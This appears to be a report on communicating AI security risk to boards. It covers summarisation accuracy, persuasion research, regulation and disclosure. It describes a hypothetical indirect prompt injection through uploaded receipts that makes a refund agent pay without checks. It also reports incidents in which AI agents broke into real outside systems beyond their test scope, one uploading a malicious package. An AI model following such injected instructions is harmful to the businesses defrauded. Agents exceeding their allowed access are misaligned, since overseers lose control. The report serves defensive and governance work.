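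It is less clear whether AI saves time. Google (2024) reported writing incident summaries 51% faster with generative AI. In the later experiment, analysts took an average of 250 seconds to edit an AI draft and 310 to write a summary from scratch, a difference that could be due to chance. They may have spent most of that time reading about an unfamiliar incident. One analyst also valued writing the summary as a way to check that the investigation made sense, and a security team would lose this check if a model wrote the summaries.

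### How the uncertainty gets lost

Medical records are a good test of whether models preserve uncertainty, because "possible pneumonia" and "pneumonia" call for different treatment. In *Possible or Definite?*, Du, Lu and Qu (2026) had three language models turn 1,200 clinical documents into summaries for doctors and plain-language versions for patients, with and without an instruction to preserve uncertainty. The table covers only the diagnoses and findings that the models kept in their text.

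| Task | Kept the original degree of certainty | Became a definite statement |
|---|---|---|
| Summary for doctors | 43–46% | 38–42% |
| Summary for doctors, told to preserve uncertainty | 56–63% | 24–29% |
| Plain version for patients | 34–39% | 43–45% |
| Plain version for patients, told to preserve uncertainty | 43–48% | 34–40% |

The plain versions did worst, and a board summary is more like them than like a note between doctors. The percentages are rough because the researchers labelled the statements automatically, with about 82% accuracy in a manual check, and because about a third of the statements were firm denials ("no pneumonia") rather than expressions of doubt.

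A summary that omits a qualification can change a decision even if every sentence in it is true. In *When Summaries Distort Decisions*, Lee, Lee and colleagues (2026) had a language model summarise 300 sections of large US companies' quarterly filings. Other models then classified each company's outlook as good, bad or neutral. The classification changed in 31.5% of cases when the models received a simple summary instead of the original, but in only 7% when they received the original again.

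Caveats, comparisons and other context made up 25% of the facts in the filings but 9% of those in the summaries. Asking for this context to be kept lowered the share of changed judgements to 21.2%. For transcripts of investor calls, the same request lowered the share only slightly, from 24.9% to 22.1%. The readers in this experiment were AI models, so a finance chief might react differently.

Models also have trouble choosing words for uncertainty. In *Consistent but Miscalibrated*, Cerda-Mardini, Chandar and Madathil (2026) asked nine models to describe simulated predictions. The strongest, GPT-5.4, scored 0.96 out of 1 for matching words such as "unlikely" to the size of a probability, but only 0.37 for describing how certain the prediction was, or 0.57 under another measure of uncertainty. The models tended to call every prediction "somewhat certain" or "somewhat uncertain". The retailer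 therefore has a good reason to keep "5% to 15%, mostly a guess" word for word in the summary.

All these tests used models older or smaller than the best ones available in late 2026, which may make fewer mistakes. Checking would still be necessary, because people check less when they rarely find a mistake.

Telling directors that AI wrote a summary may not stop it from influencing them either. In *First Impressions* (2026), people who read AI summaries alongside user reviews said they trusted the reviews more. Yet the summaries often influenced them, even ones they had marked as unhelpful. These people were not managers, but there is no obvious reason directors would be unaffected.

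The source may also be wrong before anyone summarises it. *Beyond Automation* (Yu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) studied penetration testers working with a language model and found that the reports the model wrote could be inaccurate or incomplete. Someone therefore has to check the technical finding against the evidence, as well as the board summary against the finding.

### One finding, written twice

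Suppose a red team tests the retailer's refund assistant and sends the engineers this finding, with invented figures like the rest of the example:

> Finding 7 is a high-severity indirect prompt injection vulnerability. Instructions injected through text extracted from uploaded receipts make the agent call the refund function without checking order history. The attack succeeded with 30 of 1,000 test receipts, and the function has no rate limit. The proposed fix is an input filter and a daily cap.

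An engineer can act on that, but a director can't. Google's analysts worked to a useful standard for summaries: complete, correct, concise and free of jargon, with the issue, its impact, the action taken and the next steps. However, they were describing incidents that had already happened. A board paper about a risk also has to cover what nobody knows yet and what the directors should decide:

> We are asking you to decide whether the assistant may keep paying online refunds without human approval, if we limit the loss from any one incident to $200,000. It handles about 200,000 refund requests a year. A fraudster could hide instructions in a receipt and repeatedly collect refunds they aren't owed. We would probably lose between $0.5 million and $3.5 million before stopping it. We put the chance of this at 5% to 15% in the next year, but this is mostly a guess. In last month's test, 30 of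 1,000 altered receipts worked, but we don't know how often criminals will try. We have found no such fraud so far, but we have not been looking for it.

The options would follow in a table:

| Option | Yearly cost | Effect |
|---|---|---|
| Change nothing | $0 | An incident could cost up to $3.5 million |
| Limit total refunds per day | $18,000 | Keeps the loss from any incident below $200,000 |
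| Buy a filter for hidden instructions | $160,000, including lost business | May prevent 60% of incidents, but the rest could cost as much as before |
| Have a person approve every refund | About $8 million | The assistant can no longer pay out by itself |

The second version is longer because removing jargon is only a small part of the revision. It omits "Severity: high" because a director can't tell what the severity is being compared with. It keeps the test result but states next to it what remains uncertain.

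The request has also changed. The engineers need a filter or a cap, and an executive can approve $18,000 without the board. The directors need to decide whether a machine should pay out the company's money unsupervised and how much the company is willing to lose if someone tricks it, and they can do this without knowing what a function call is.

Nobody has tested this layout on a board. If a language model writes the draft, the red team member who made the finding should compare it with the original, starting with the paragraph on what the company doesn't know.

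## Do demonstrations, exercises and incidents persuade managers?

The online retailer's red team could write a board paper, and could also let the directors watch the refund assistant pay out on an altered receipt. Security teams also walk executives through fictional incidents and describe real ones at other companies. Researchers have measured how experiences like these change choices in games and hypothetical problems, mostly about ordinary cybersecurity, storms or space missions. Nobody appears to have measured whether such experiences change how much a company spends on protecting its AI models.

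### Why a vivid example can change a judgement

People often judge how likely something is by how easily they can think of examples. Tversky and Kahneman described this habit in *Availability* (1973). In one experiment, people listened to 16 pairs of personality traits, each repeated up to four times. They later recalled 41% of the pairs that naturally go together, such as "selfish" and "greedy", but only 19% of the unrelated pairs. A separate group of 73 people estimated how often they had heard each pair. Their estimates were mostly accurate, but consistently slightly higher for the related pairs.

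For real risks, Tversky and Kahneman relied on everyday observation. They expected that many readers had seen an overturned car by the road and then felt that an accident was more likely. A driver who sees the car learns almost nothing about the chance of a crash, but can now picture one easily.

The same habit can make people underestimate a risk. Tversky and Kahneman suggest that people treat an event as impossible or very unlikely if they can't think of a plausible way for it to happen. A director who has never heard of prompt injection may make this mistake, and a demonstration would help. But it might also leave the director thinking that such fraud is common, although it doesn't show how often criminals will try it.

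One compelling story can also distract managers from other risks. Directors who have watched the receipt trick might buy a filter and never ask what happens if the assistant pays wrong refunds when nobody is attacking it. Past experience can also limit the losses that managers worry about. Tversky and Kahneman quote a 1962 study of flood plains in which recent floods seemed to set that limit. If the retailer's worst fraud so far cost $60,000, its executives may find it hard to take a loss of $3.5 million seriously, however clear the board paper is.

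Vivid messages seem to persuade people a little better than plain ones. *Revealing the elusive effects of vividness* (Blondé and Girandola, 2016) pooled 43 experiments with 7,575 people, many of them students. The experiments compared, for example, a photograph with a diagram, or a personal story with statistics. On average, the vivid version shifted attitudes by 0.31 standard deviations and intentions by 0.39. For attitudes, this means that if you picked one person at random from each group, the one who saw the vivid message would be more favourable about 59% of the time.

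The true effect is probably smaller, because Blondé and Girandola had to leave out studies that reported a non-significant result without the underlying figures. Some experiments found that vivid messages persuaded people less, perhaps because the details distracted them from the argument. In two others, people rated the vivid message as more persuasive, but it did not change their attitudes. A red team should therefore not assume that managers who find a demonstration impressive are willing to pay.

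### What a demonstration leaves out

A sensible demonstration uses a copy of the system with invented customers, so it can't cost anyone money. The retailer's red team would submit a normal-looking receipt, and the directors would see the system issue a refund for an order that doesn't exist.

The team would naturally choose a receipt that works. In its test, only 30 of 1,000 altered receipts did, so the directors would be certain to see the attack succeed, although it fails 97% of the time. Choosing receipts at random could mislead them in the other direction. If each receipt has a 3% chance of working and the team tries ten, there is a 74% chance that all ten fail, and the directors might conclude that the assistant is safe. But a fraudster who sends 100 has a 95% chance that at least one works. It is probably fairest to show a receipt that works and say how many failed.

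Published first-hand accounts of such demonstrations seem to be rare. The closest is from the tester in China whose team faked disaster reports. The fake reports got the leaders' attention but led them to halt the attacks.

### Investing in a simulated company

A demonstration shows one attack, whereas a security budget has effects over several years. Jalali (2017), in *Decision-Making and Biases in Cybersecurity Capability Development*, built a computer game to study how people handle the delay between security spending and its effects. The game concerned cybersecurity in general, not AI specifically.

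Players ran a company for five simulated years. Each year they could spend up to 5% of the IT budget on each of prevention, detection and response, and this spending reduced that year's profit. Protection built up gradually, and finding and repairing affected systems took months, so a player who waited for the first attack was too late to avoid much of the damage. Every run included five attacks. In the first level, they always came at the same times and with the same severity. In the second, the timing and severity of each attack were random, although the total severity stayed the same.

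The players were 38 professionals at a cybersecurity conference, with an average of 15 years' experience in IT and security, and 29 master's students with none. Everyone had ten minutes per level and could play as often as they liked. Together they completed 1,479 runs.

The professionals did not do significantly better than the students at either level. Players who invested early made noticeably less money at first, and waiting looked like the better strategy until the attacks began. A finance chief reading a real company's accounts faces the same problem, because the cost of protection appears immediately and the benefit may not appear for years.

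Jalali sometimes calls the professionals managers, but they were attendees at a cybersecurity conference, and some may never have controlled a budget. The result is therefore better evidence about security staff than about the executives who approve their requests.

Jalali also concludes that professionals can learn to invest early by repeating the game, since those who played more runs tended to have higher best scores (correlations of 0.35 and 0.32 in the two levels). This is weaker evidence of learning than it seems, because someone who plays 12 runs will usually have a better best score than someone who plays six, even if neither learns anything. The students' correlations were also slightly higher, at 0.39 and 0.34, though the paper does not mark them as significant.

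The professionals who improved fastest against the fixed attacks tended to improve least against the random ones. They may have learned the timing of the attacks rather than a general lesson about investing early, or they may have had less left to learn.

### A team game with a budget

Companies usually make such decisions in groups. *The best laid plans or lack thereof* (Shreeve, Hallett and colleagues, 2021) examines how groups made decisions in a tabletop game about ordinary cybersecurity. A large public organisation in the UK had run the game with 948 people in 208 sessions, at companies, workshops and conferences.

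Each team protected a small hydroelectric company. In each of four rounds, the team received $100,000 of game money to spend on measures such as firewalls ($30,000 each), staff training ($30,000) or security cameras ($50,000 per site). After each round, the team learned which attacks had succeeded. A large enough loss could bankrupt the company.

| Teams with at least one | Number of teams | Went bankrupt | Average loss of the rest |
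|---|---|---|---|
| Executive or director, including CISOs | 44 | 38% | $156,000 |
| Manager | 38 | 29% | $150,000 |
| Cybersecurity specialist | 80 | 26% | $173,000 |
| Risk specialist | 62 | 30% | $151,000 |
| IT or other technical employee | 35 | 43% | $152,000 |
| All teams | 208 | 30% | $165,000 |

About half of the teams were mixed, so a team can appear in several rows. None of these groups differed significantly from the average once the researchers corrected for multiple comparisons. Mixed teams did no better than teams of one profession.

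The groups may still differ in ways the game was too small to detect. With 44 teams, the true bankruptcy rate for teams with an executive or director could plausibly be anywhere from about a quarter to a half. Only one team consisted entirely of executives and directors, and only two of managers, so we can't tell from the study how a board would do by itself. Security teams still have some reason for modesty, since specialists protected the company no better than the people they usually advise.

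The game also suggests why an incident can persuade people when a report does not. Teams could buy a threat assessment, a short summary of likely attackers and their methods. Several of the eight teams whose discussions the researchers transcribed, all of them security specialists, dismissed it and then suffered attacks it described. One player called it "not useful at all". But after intruders broke into the power plant at the end of the second round, many of the 208 teams bought cameras in the third.

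This is probably the clearest sign in these studies that an incident can change spending, although the money wasn't real. The incident may not explain every purchase, because some teams may have planned to buy cameras later anyway. One team had called them a luxury for the first year.

The reaction was not necessarily wise, either. Shreeve and colleagues call it "knee-jerk" because teams treated the symptom and neglected other weaknesses. Other teams hardly reacted. One ignored the break-in and never bought cameras, so it missed someone returning for a hidden device that recorded keystrokes. Another went without antivirus software after a ransomware attack and changed its mind only after a second infection. A real incident at the lender might likewise persuade the executives to buy whatever would have stopped it, but leave the credit model as exposed as before.

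### Near misses can reassure people

A company with no serious incident to learn from may still have had several near misses. Logging them helps estimate a risk, but using them to persuade managers may backfire.

Dillon and Tinsley (2008), in *How Near-Misses Influence Decision Making Under Risk*, asked students, NASA employees and NASA contractors to rate a project manager whose decisions had led to success, failure or a near miss. They rated the manager who had avoided failure by luck about as highly as the one who had succeeded. In further experiments, people who knew about a near miss felt safer and made riskier choices than people who didn't, although they hadn't necessarily lowered their estimate of the probability. An executive could therefore accept that the retailer's risk is 5% to 15% a year and still feel safe because nothing happened last time.

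An event's effect on decisions depends partly on how people interpret it. *How Near-Miss Events Amplify or Attenuate Risky Decision Making* (Tinsley, Dillon and Cronin, 2012) examines decisions about hurricane evacuation, Caribbean cruises and deep-water drilling. People took more risk when they saw a near miss as a disaster that did not occur, and were more willing to take precautions when they saw it as a disaster that almost happened.

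It is less clear that even an alarming near miss makes people more careful than they would have been without one. In *Interpreting near misses* (2014), risk communication consultant Peter Sandman reads the research as showing that people who hear about a near miss that only luck kept from becoming an accident are about as likely to take precautions as people who hear of none. Dillon and Tinsley's *Near-miss events, risk messages, and decision making* (2015) is consistent with this. In its hurricane experiment, people who heard about a harmless near miss were less likely to protect themselves than people who heard nothing or who heard about a near miss with visible bad effects. On this reading, describing a near miss well mostly keeps it from making people less careful.

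Sandman also explains why it can be reasonable to find near misses reassuring. A safety specialist who knows that there is one accident for every 50 near misses will treat each near miss as a warning. Someone who doesn't know the ratio may conclude from 100 near misses without an accident that accidents are rare. Hardly anyone knows the ratio for attacks on models. If the retailer's team reports that it caught 40 malicious receipts this quarter, the executives may well conclude, perhaps correctly, that the defences are working.

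The team should therefore explain what prevented the loss. "Staff caught a fraud attempt" suggests a control that works. If an employee covering for a sick colleague happened to notice the receipts, and no routine check would have found them, the report should include that.

*Heuristics and biases in cyber security dilemmas* (Rosoff, Cui and John, 2013) tested this in cybersecurity by having people recall one of three past experiences before choosing how to respond to a security problem. People were most likely to choose the safer response after recalling an incident that had led to data loss, less likely after a near miss, and least likely after a false alarm. This comparison doesn't show whether a near miss made people more careful than no experience. In the first experiment, a near miss made people choose more safely, but only when the problem described gains. The study tested individual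 choices rather than decisions about company budgets.

BYU News' *What your company can learn from NASA's tragedies* describes research in which NASA was better at recording near misses and learning from them when its leaders emphasised safety and the significance of a project. A CISO who wants to hear about the machine learning team's near misses may first need an executive to show that reporting them is welcome.

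### False alarms

False alarms ranked low in the experiment by Rosoff and colleagues, which suggests that exaggerating threats is risky. If a CISO tells the board that an attack is imminent and none comes, the board may be less willing to approve the next request.

*A Controlled Experiment on the Impact of Intrusion Detection False Alarm Rate* (2023) compared two groups sorting simulated security alerts, of which 50% were false for one group and 86% for the other. The group with more false alarms took 40% longer, and its precision (the share of alerts marked as real that were real) was 47% lower. But precision falls when real attacks are rarer, even if people judge each alert equally well. Someone who accepts 80% of real alerts and 20% of false ones would have a precision of 80% in the first group and 39% in the second. The two groups did not differ significantly in the share of real attacks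 they caught. The experiment therefore doesn't show that false alarms made people ignore real alerts, and sorting alerts is very different from approving a budget.

### How organisations run AI incident exercises

In a tabletop exercise, people discuss what they would do in an invented incident, without touching real systems. The US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) has run two about AI. OpenAI, Amazon, Microsoft, Nvidia, the FBI and the National Security Agency took part, according to *Enhancing AI security incident response through collaborative exercises*, an account by Cisco, which also participated. In the first exercise, CISA simulated an incident involving an AI-enabled system, and participants worked through how their organisations would share information and respond together.

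CISA's *Joint Cyber Defense Collaborative (JCDC) Artificial Intelligence Cyber Tabletop Exercise Series* lists the official aims as opportunities to share information, ways for government and companies to work together, and areas for joint work on AI incidents. These aims had little to do with persuading anyone to spend money. The second exercise tested a draft playbook with AI companies and operators of critical infrastructure. Axios' *Microsoft, OpenAI, Nvidia join feds for first AI attack simulation* (2024) reports that the first exercise helped CISA work out whom to contact in an AI incident and identify possible new threats. These results are useful, but they don't show that any participant changed a budget.

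An exercise for a small company can involve the chief executive directly. *The Credential That Should Have Expired* (2026), published by Synergetic Solutions, which offers to run such exercises, is about an invented business with 35 employees. Its AI support agent starts changing the records of customers who never asked for help, using a credential that should have expired months earlier. The cause might be the software, an outsider with the credential or a customer's cleverly worded request. Six people, including the chief executive and the head of engineering, have to act before they know the cause. Under the ground rules, nobody is to blame, some reports will turn out to be wrong, and participants must respond with the people, tools and plans they have today.

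That last rule could be valuable for the retailer. A facilitator might describe a Friday evening when refunds are running at three times the normal rate and the head of customer service is on a plane, then ask who may switch off the assistant. If nobody in the room knows, the executives can decide that day without spending anything, whether or not they later buy the filter.

Like a demonstration, an exercise can't show how likely an incident is, because the organizers decide that it will happen. The executives might leave convinced that they need the filter when they have only learned that they need a phone list. A facilitator could reduce this risk by leaving the vendor's prices out of the exercise and showing the estimated range again when the executives discuss money.

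AI exercises also involve people far more senior than a typical CISO. Sellers (2026), in *G7 to war-game AI cyberattacks on banks as regulators sound systemic alarm*, reports that finance ministers approved tabletop drills on frontier AI. Raw Story's *AI brass war-gaming political revolt after a ‘catastrophic’ event insiders call inevitable* (2026) relays an Axios report that senior leaders at Anthropic, OpenAI and other AI companies are rehearsing for a possible backlash from the public and Washington after a disaster. Such a rehearsal could prepare a company for the backlash without making its models safer.

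### Did the AI incidents of 2026 change anything?

Security teams had real incidents to cite in 2026. Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reports that in June an OpenAI agent breached a data portal of Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. The government did not learn of it until September. The prime minister called the direct effects minor but the incident "completely unacceptable".

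Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) covers four cases in which its Claude models broke into real outside systems during cybersecurity tests. Their instructions described a simulation, but a configuration error had connected the models to the internet. Anthropic concluded that the models had pursued their tasks recklessly and discounted evidence that the systems were real. One model uploaded a malicious package to a public software repository.

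The business press brought such events to executives' attention. *Why AI agents go rogue* (Alexis, 2026) covered incidents at OpenAI and Anthropic for finance chiefs, and TechTarget's *When AI agents go rogue* (2026) addressed business leaders more broadly. *US Agencies Detail Incident Response Practices for Rogue AI Agents* (Townsend, 2026) reports that US agencies published ten voluntary practices for handling incidents with rogue agents.

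None of this shows that a company changed its budget or its board's agenda, and no published study seems to compare either one before and after the disclosures. The closest evidence is about ordinary breaches. CISOs told Lowry and colleagues that boards asked more questions after a breach at another company made the news, but those interviews don't show whether companies then spent more. Even if AI security budgets had risen since the summer, it would be hard to tell whether the disclosures were the cause, because a company that runs more agents has reason to spend more on protecting them anyway.

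The near-miss experiments suggest that directors could react to the Medicare breach in opposite ways. One may notice that an AI agent got into a government health portal, and another that the direct effects were minor. If a CISO mentions the breach, some directors may not hear it as a warning.

These incidents also support some requests much better than others. Neither case involved extraction, for example, which is what worries the lender's machine learning team. If the lender's CISO opened with the Medicare breach, the directors might approve the $80,000 out of a general unease about AI, without understanding the risk any better. For a company whose own agents can reach outside systems, the incidents are a good reason to check what those agents can do. The retailer's CISO might write, with invented details:

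> In June, an OpenAI agent got into an Australian government portal. Our refund assistant can't reach outside systems, so it couldn't do the same. Our three coding agents can reach them, and nobody has reviewed their permissions since March. We would like an engineer to spend two weeks on this.

If the agents' permissions turn out to be fine, the company has lost two weeks of one person's work.

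## What do laws, auditors, insurers and investors add?

Managers can dismiss an incident at another company by deciding that nothing similar could happen to theirs. They have less freedom to dismiss a risk when a law, a customer's contract or an insurance policy sets requirements for it, because the company has to meet them even if no one on the board finds the risk convincing. Discussion inside the company then shifts from whether the risk is real to whether the company has met its duty.

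An outside requirement can win approval for a request that would otherwise be rejected. The lender's finance chief can doubt the 5% chance of a leak while nobody has measured it. But suppose a bank that buys the lender's credit scores brings in $300,000 of profit a year, and will renew its contract only if the lender limits what clients can learn about individual customers. The training method that does this costs $80,000 a year, so it is worth buying even if nobody attacks the model, unless the less accurate scores lose the lender more than $220,000 a year elsewhere.

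The practitioner who obtained privacy certifications for big clients was responding to the same kind of pressure. But a duty also changes what managers want to buy. A finance chief who believes customer data might leak wants to prevent that, while one who believes only that the bank wants proof will look for the cheapest proof, which may be a certificate.

The main outside demands differ a good deal in force:

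| Source of the demand | Force in December 2026 | What it requires of management or the board |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, high-risk systems | Law, but the main duties start in December 2027 or August 2028 | Protect the model from attack, assign competent people to oversee it, define managers' responsibilities |
| US annual reports | Law, with the rules under review | Tell investors about material risks and how the company manages cybersecurity |
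| UK Corporate Governance Code | Covers financial years from January 2026, for companies that apply the code | State whether important internal controls worked |
| NIST AI Risk Management Framework | Voluntary | Take responsibility for decisions about AI risk |
| ISO/IEC 42001 | Voluntary unless a contract requires it | Justify every control adopted or left out |
| Insurance policies | Binding once signed | Answer the insurer's questions truthfully |
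| Customers' contracts | Binding once signed | Whatever the customer negotiated |

### The EU AI Act, with later deadlines

The AI Act is unusually explicit about attacks on models. The AI Act Service Desk's *Article 15* requires systems that the act classes as high-risk to have measures, where appropriate, against poisoning, inputs designed to make a model err, and "confidentiality attacks". This list covers evasion and probably the extraction that worries the lender. It doesn't mention prompt injection, though a hidden instruction could count as an input designed to cause a mistake.

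The European Commission's *AI Act* summary gives CV-sorting software and credit scoring as examples of high-risk uses, so a lender that sells scores to banks in the EU would have to comply with the rules for such uses. The maximum fine for breaking these rules is €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher, with a lower limit for small companies.

These duties have not started yet. The law firm Cooley reports that an amending law, the Digital Omnibus on AI, took effect on 27 July 2026, six days before many of them were due to apply. Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026) gives the new dates as 2 December 2027 for uses such as credit scoring and 2 August 2028 for AI in products that already have their own EU safety rules. Systems in the first group that are on the market before December 2027 are exempt unless someone substantially modifies them later. However, those intended for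 public authorities must comply by August 2030.

A CISO who told the board in spring that the company had until August to protect its credit model was right at the time, but the deadline was then postponed by 16 months. A request justified only by a deadline loses its force when the deadline moves. The exemption for existing systems could even discourage improvements. If retraining the lender's model after the deadline counted as a substantial modification, the executives would have a reason not to retrain it. A lawyer would need to determine whether it counts.

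Missing technical standards contributed to the delay. A company that follows a harmonised standard, which the EU publishes for this purpose, can presume that it complies with the matching part of the law. European Parliament Research's *AI Act* (2025), last updated in October 2026, reports that one such standard, on quality management, had appeared that month and that the rest were still in development. So the lender can't yet look up how much resistance to extraction is enough.

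The law's wording may not settle it either. Nolte et al., in *Robustness and Cybersecurity in the EU Artificial Intelligence Act*, find shortcomings in these provisions. Article 15 requires an appropriate level of both accuracy and cybersecurity but doesn't specify how much of one a company may give up for the other. The lender's executives would still have to decide that. They would also have to declare the model's accuracy in the instructions for use, where customers could see that it had fallen.

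The AI Act is clearer about who must take action. *Article 17*, as published by the AI Act Service Desk, requires the company that provides a high-risk system to have a written framework setting out the responsibilities of management and other staff. According to the German engineering association VDE, a draft European standard on quality management turns this requirement into a strategy that should assign responsibility to top management.

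Under *Article 26* of the AI Act, as published by the AI Act Service Desk, companies that use someone else's high-risk system must assign oversight to people with the competence, training and authority to do it, keep logs for at least six months, and suspend the system if they have reason to think it presents a risk as the act defines it. Who may switch the system off, including outside working hours, will therefore become a legal question for these companies.

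The amendment also weakened a duty that some CISOs may have hoped to use to get executives to attend training. The Portuguese law firm Abreu Advogados explains that companies must still promote knowledge of AI but no longer have to ensure a specific level.

### Standards and outside auditors

NIST's voluntary AI Risk Management Framework has four functions: govern, map, measure and manage. *Unmitigated?* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026) counts 72 subcategories of practice within them. One subcategory is that executive leadership takes responsibility for decisions about AI risks. A CISO can use the framework to show that a request is normal practice, but an executive can decline the request without breaking any rule.

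ISO/IEC 42001 is an international standard for how an organisation manages AI, and an outside auditor can certify that a company meets it. The company must list every control in the standard and give a written reason for including or excluding it. A director can ask to read the reasons for the exclusions without knowing how the controls work.

The certificate is easy to overrate because it covers how a company manages AI, and the auditor doesn't have to try to extract any customer records. The online retailer could plausibly earn one while its refund assistant still paid out on 3% of altered receipts, provided the retailer had assessed, documented and accepted the risk.

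The largest AI developers have also made a voluntary commitment to outside audits. *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (Reuters, December 2026) reports that Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX have agreed to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by December 31, 2026. The commitment sets deadlines for an accord that the companies signed with President Trump in September, which is separate from the safety frameworks that developers write for themselves. Minimum standards for internal controls are due on January 31, 2027, a month after the hiring deadline, so the first auditors may start work before the standards they should audit against are settled.

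The accord places no duty on the lender or the retailer, but it may still help them if customers become able to ask their AI suppliers for auditors' findings.

The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces US consumer protection law, can use subpoenas to compel companies to provide documents and testimony. *FTC issues subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over safety incidents* (CBS News, October 2026) reports that the agency confirmed in mid-October that it had subpoenaed both companies. It reportedly wanted documents on safety incidents, safeguards and privacy policies. Later that month it demanded testimony from Anthropic's executives, according to *The FTC is demanding Anthropic execs testify in expanding AI safety probe* (Axios, October 2026). The subpoenas don't mean that either company broke the law.

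The FTC is relying on its existing power over unfair or deceptive practices, which covers most US businesses, not only AI developers. If the retailer promises customers that its AI is secure, it may later have to show what its managers knew, and an investigator might read the red team's written warnings. That possibility gives executives a strong reason to respond to the warnings, but it may also tempt people not to write them down.

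### Insurers and customers

Insurers influence managers through the claims they exclude and the questions they ask. In January 2026, Verisk, which drafts standard policy wording for US insurers, introduced optional clauses for general liability cover that exclude claims arising from generative AI. Each insurer decides whether to use them, so a company may learn about the exclusion only when it renews its policy.

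Those clauses concern claims by other people. If fraudsters trick the refund assistant, the retailer loses its own money and would turn to its crime or cyber policy instead. A policy that covers fraud only when someone deceives an employee may not cover fraud that works by tricking the assistant. The finance chief can ask the company's broker whether the retailer is covered without estimating how likely the fraud is. If it isn't covered, the retailer would bear the whole loss of up to $3.5 million, which a board will understand immediately.

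Insurers could in principle do much more by charging less to companies with better defences. But most aren't yet set up to track AI losses, so they can't tell how well a defence such as a filter works.

An insurer's questions still matter, because a company that answers them falsely can lose its cover. In 2022, Travelers sued to cancel the cyber policy of International Control Services, a manufacturer, alleging that the company had misstated its use of multi-factor authentication. The manufacturer agreed to the cancellation. The case concerned ordinary cybersecurity, but an executive who signs a statement that the company tests its AI models should take care that it is true, too.

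Customers can demand whatever they like, but they have to know what to ask for. A bank that sends the lender a general security questionnaire will ask about passwords and encryption, and the lender can answer every question truthfully without mentioning extraction. A more specific clause would get further:

> Once a year, the supplier will pay an independent tester to try to recover customer records through the scoring interface, and will send us the results.

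### What companies tell investors

US public companies must describe their most significant risks in a yearly filing called a 10-K. Since 2023, the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) has also required them to describe how they manage and govern cybersecurity risk. The SEC has no equivalent requirement for AI, so a 10-K covers model-level risks only if the company considers them material or includes them under cybersecurity.

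Uberti-Bona Marin, Rijsbosch and colleagues (2025) note in *Are Companies Taking AI Risks Seriously?* that false or incomplete filings can lead to enforcement or lawsuits, and that the SEC has already fined companies for misleading claims about AI. A CISO can therefore argue that if a filing says the company tests its models for security, someone should be able to show evidence of those tests.

The SEC is now trying to shorten these filings. *Statement by Chair Atkins on Reforming Regulation S-K* (Atkins, 2026), issued in January, invited proposals for limiting the rules to material information. Another commissioner has suggested simplifying the cybersecurity item, according to Mondaq. The SEC (2026) has also proposed abolishing the shareholder proposal rule, which investors can use to put questions about AI to a vote. WilmerHale's *SEC Proposes Sweeping Overhaul of Executive and Director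 Compensation Disclosure Requirements* (2026) describes a November plan to reduce reporting on executives' pay. Companies would probably still have to disclose a material model-level risk, but investors may have fewer ways to ask about risks that are left out of filings.

For financial years that began in 2026 or later, boards that apply the UK Corporate Governance Code must declare whether their company's material internal controls worked (Jaworski and Sutton, 2026, *The AI Risk Observatory*). If a control on an AI system is material, a director has a personal interest in seeing evidence of whether it worked before making that declaration.

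Three studies have examined what companies write about AI risk. Uberti-Bona Marin and colleagues searched more than 30,000 10-K filings from over 7,000 companies for AI terms. The share of companies that mentioned AI among their risks rose from 4% for 2020 to 43% for 2024. Two researchers then labelled 444 sentences from 50 companies: the ten largest technology firms, 20 chosen at random, and 20 that had just begun to mention AI as a risk without describing it as part of their business.

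Jaworski and Sutton used a language model to classify passages about AI in 9,821 annual reports from 1,362 companies listed in the UK. They compared the results with 474 passages that one person had labelled. The model found 97% of the passages about risk, but it agreed much less well with the human labels on the type of risk. The overall trend is therefore more reliable than the figure for any one type.

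Saeri and colleagues studied the world's 100 largest listed companies and a random 100 of the next 900. They collected 539 documents, mostly in early 2026, including annual reports and AI policies, and checked them for 24 specific risks. A language model proposed the classifications, and people reviewed every one.

| Study | Any AI risk | Attacks that use AI | Attacks on AI systems |
|---|---|---|---|
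| Uberti-Bona Marin and colleagues | 43% of US companies, for 2024 | 27 of the 50 companies | 15 of the 50 companies |
| Jaworski and Sutton | 41.2% of UK reports, 2025 | 25.7%, combined with attacks on AI systems | Not counted separately |
| Saeri and colleagues, largest 100 | 68% | 35%, including weapons | 15% |
| Saeri and colleagues, largest 1,000 (estimate) | 38% | 16.1%, including weapons | 2.4% |

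The researchers deliberately included groups such as the technology giants, so the 15 of 50 can't be generalized to all US companies. The 2.4% is also uncertain, with a plausible range of 1.5% to 6.4%. But where the studies count the two kinds of attack separately, companies mention criminals' use of AI at least about twice as often as attacks on AI systems. A director who reads about "AI-related cyber threats" in the annual report could easily assume the phrase covers the lender's credit model, when the passage is about convincing phishing emails.

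Most statements also lack detail. In 2025, only 4.3% of the UK reports had a discussion of AI risk that Jaworski and Sutton classed as substantive, meaning it described a specific mechanism along with concrete controls, named systems or measurable targets. Reports usually just named an area of risk. Of the 100 largest companies in the world, 71 reported at least one measure against AI risks, but they rarely linked it to a particular risk. Only four reports in the whole UK collection described a real incident caused by AI.

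A company that publishes a vague report may still be well protected. It may be keeping details from competitors and attackers, or fear that a specific admission will be used against it in court. Saeri and colleagues conclude that outsiders can't distinguish a company that manages its AI risks quietly from one that doesn't manage them. A finance chief who looks up competitors' filings to find out how much protection is normal has the same problem.

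### Does compliance bring protection?

The best evidence that a reporting duty can change what companies do comes from climate policy. Saeri and colleagues cite a study which found that listed UK companies cut their emissions by about 8% relative to European peers after the government made them report them. Companies can measure emissions in tonnes and compare them from year to year, but nobody has a similar unit for how well a credit model resists extraction, so a company can much more easily fill a report about it with general statements instead of measurements.

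Uberti-Bona Marin and colleagues cite research showing that companies wrote more about cyber risks after the SEC issued guidance, but researchers disagree about whether the statements improved. In the UK, 57.8% of companies' annual reports from London's main market mentioned AI risk in 2025, compared with 6.4% from AIM, a market for smaller companies with lighter rules. Some of that gap must be due to company size, since smaller companies have fewer people to write their reports.

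Compliance can lead companies to commit money. As an example of a substantive statement, Jaworski and Sutton use a company that set aside £5 million to bring three high-risk systems into line with the AI Act. The statement doesn't show whether any of the three systems became harder to attack.

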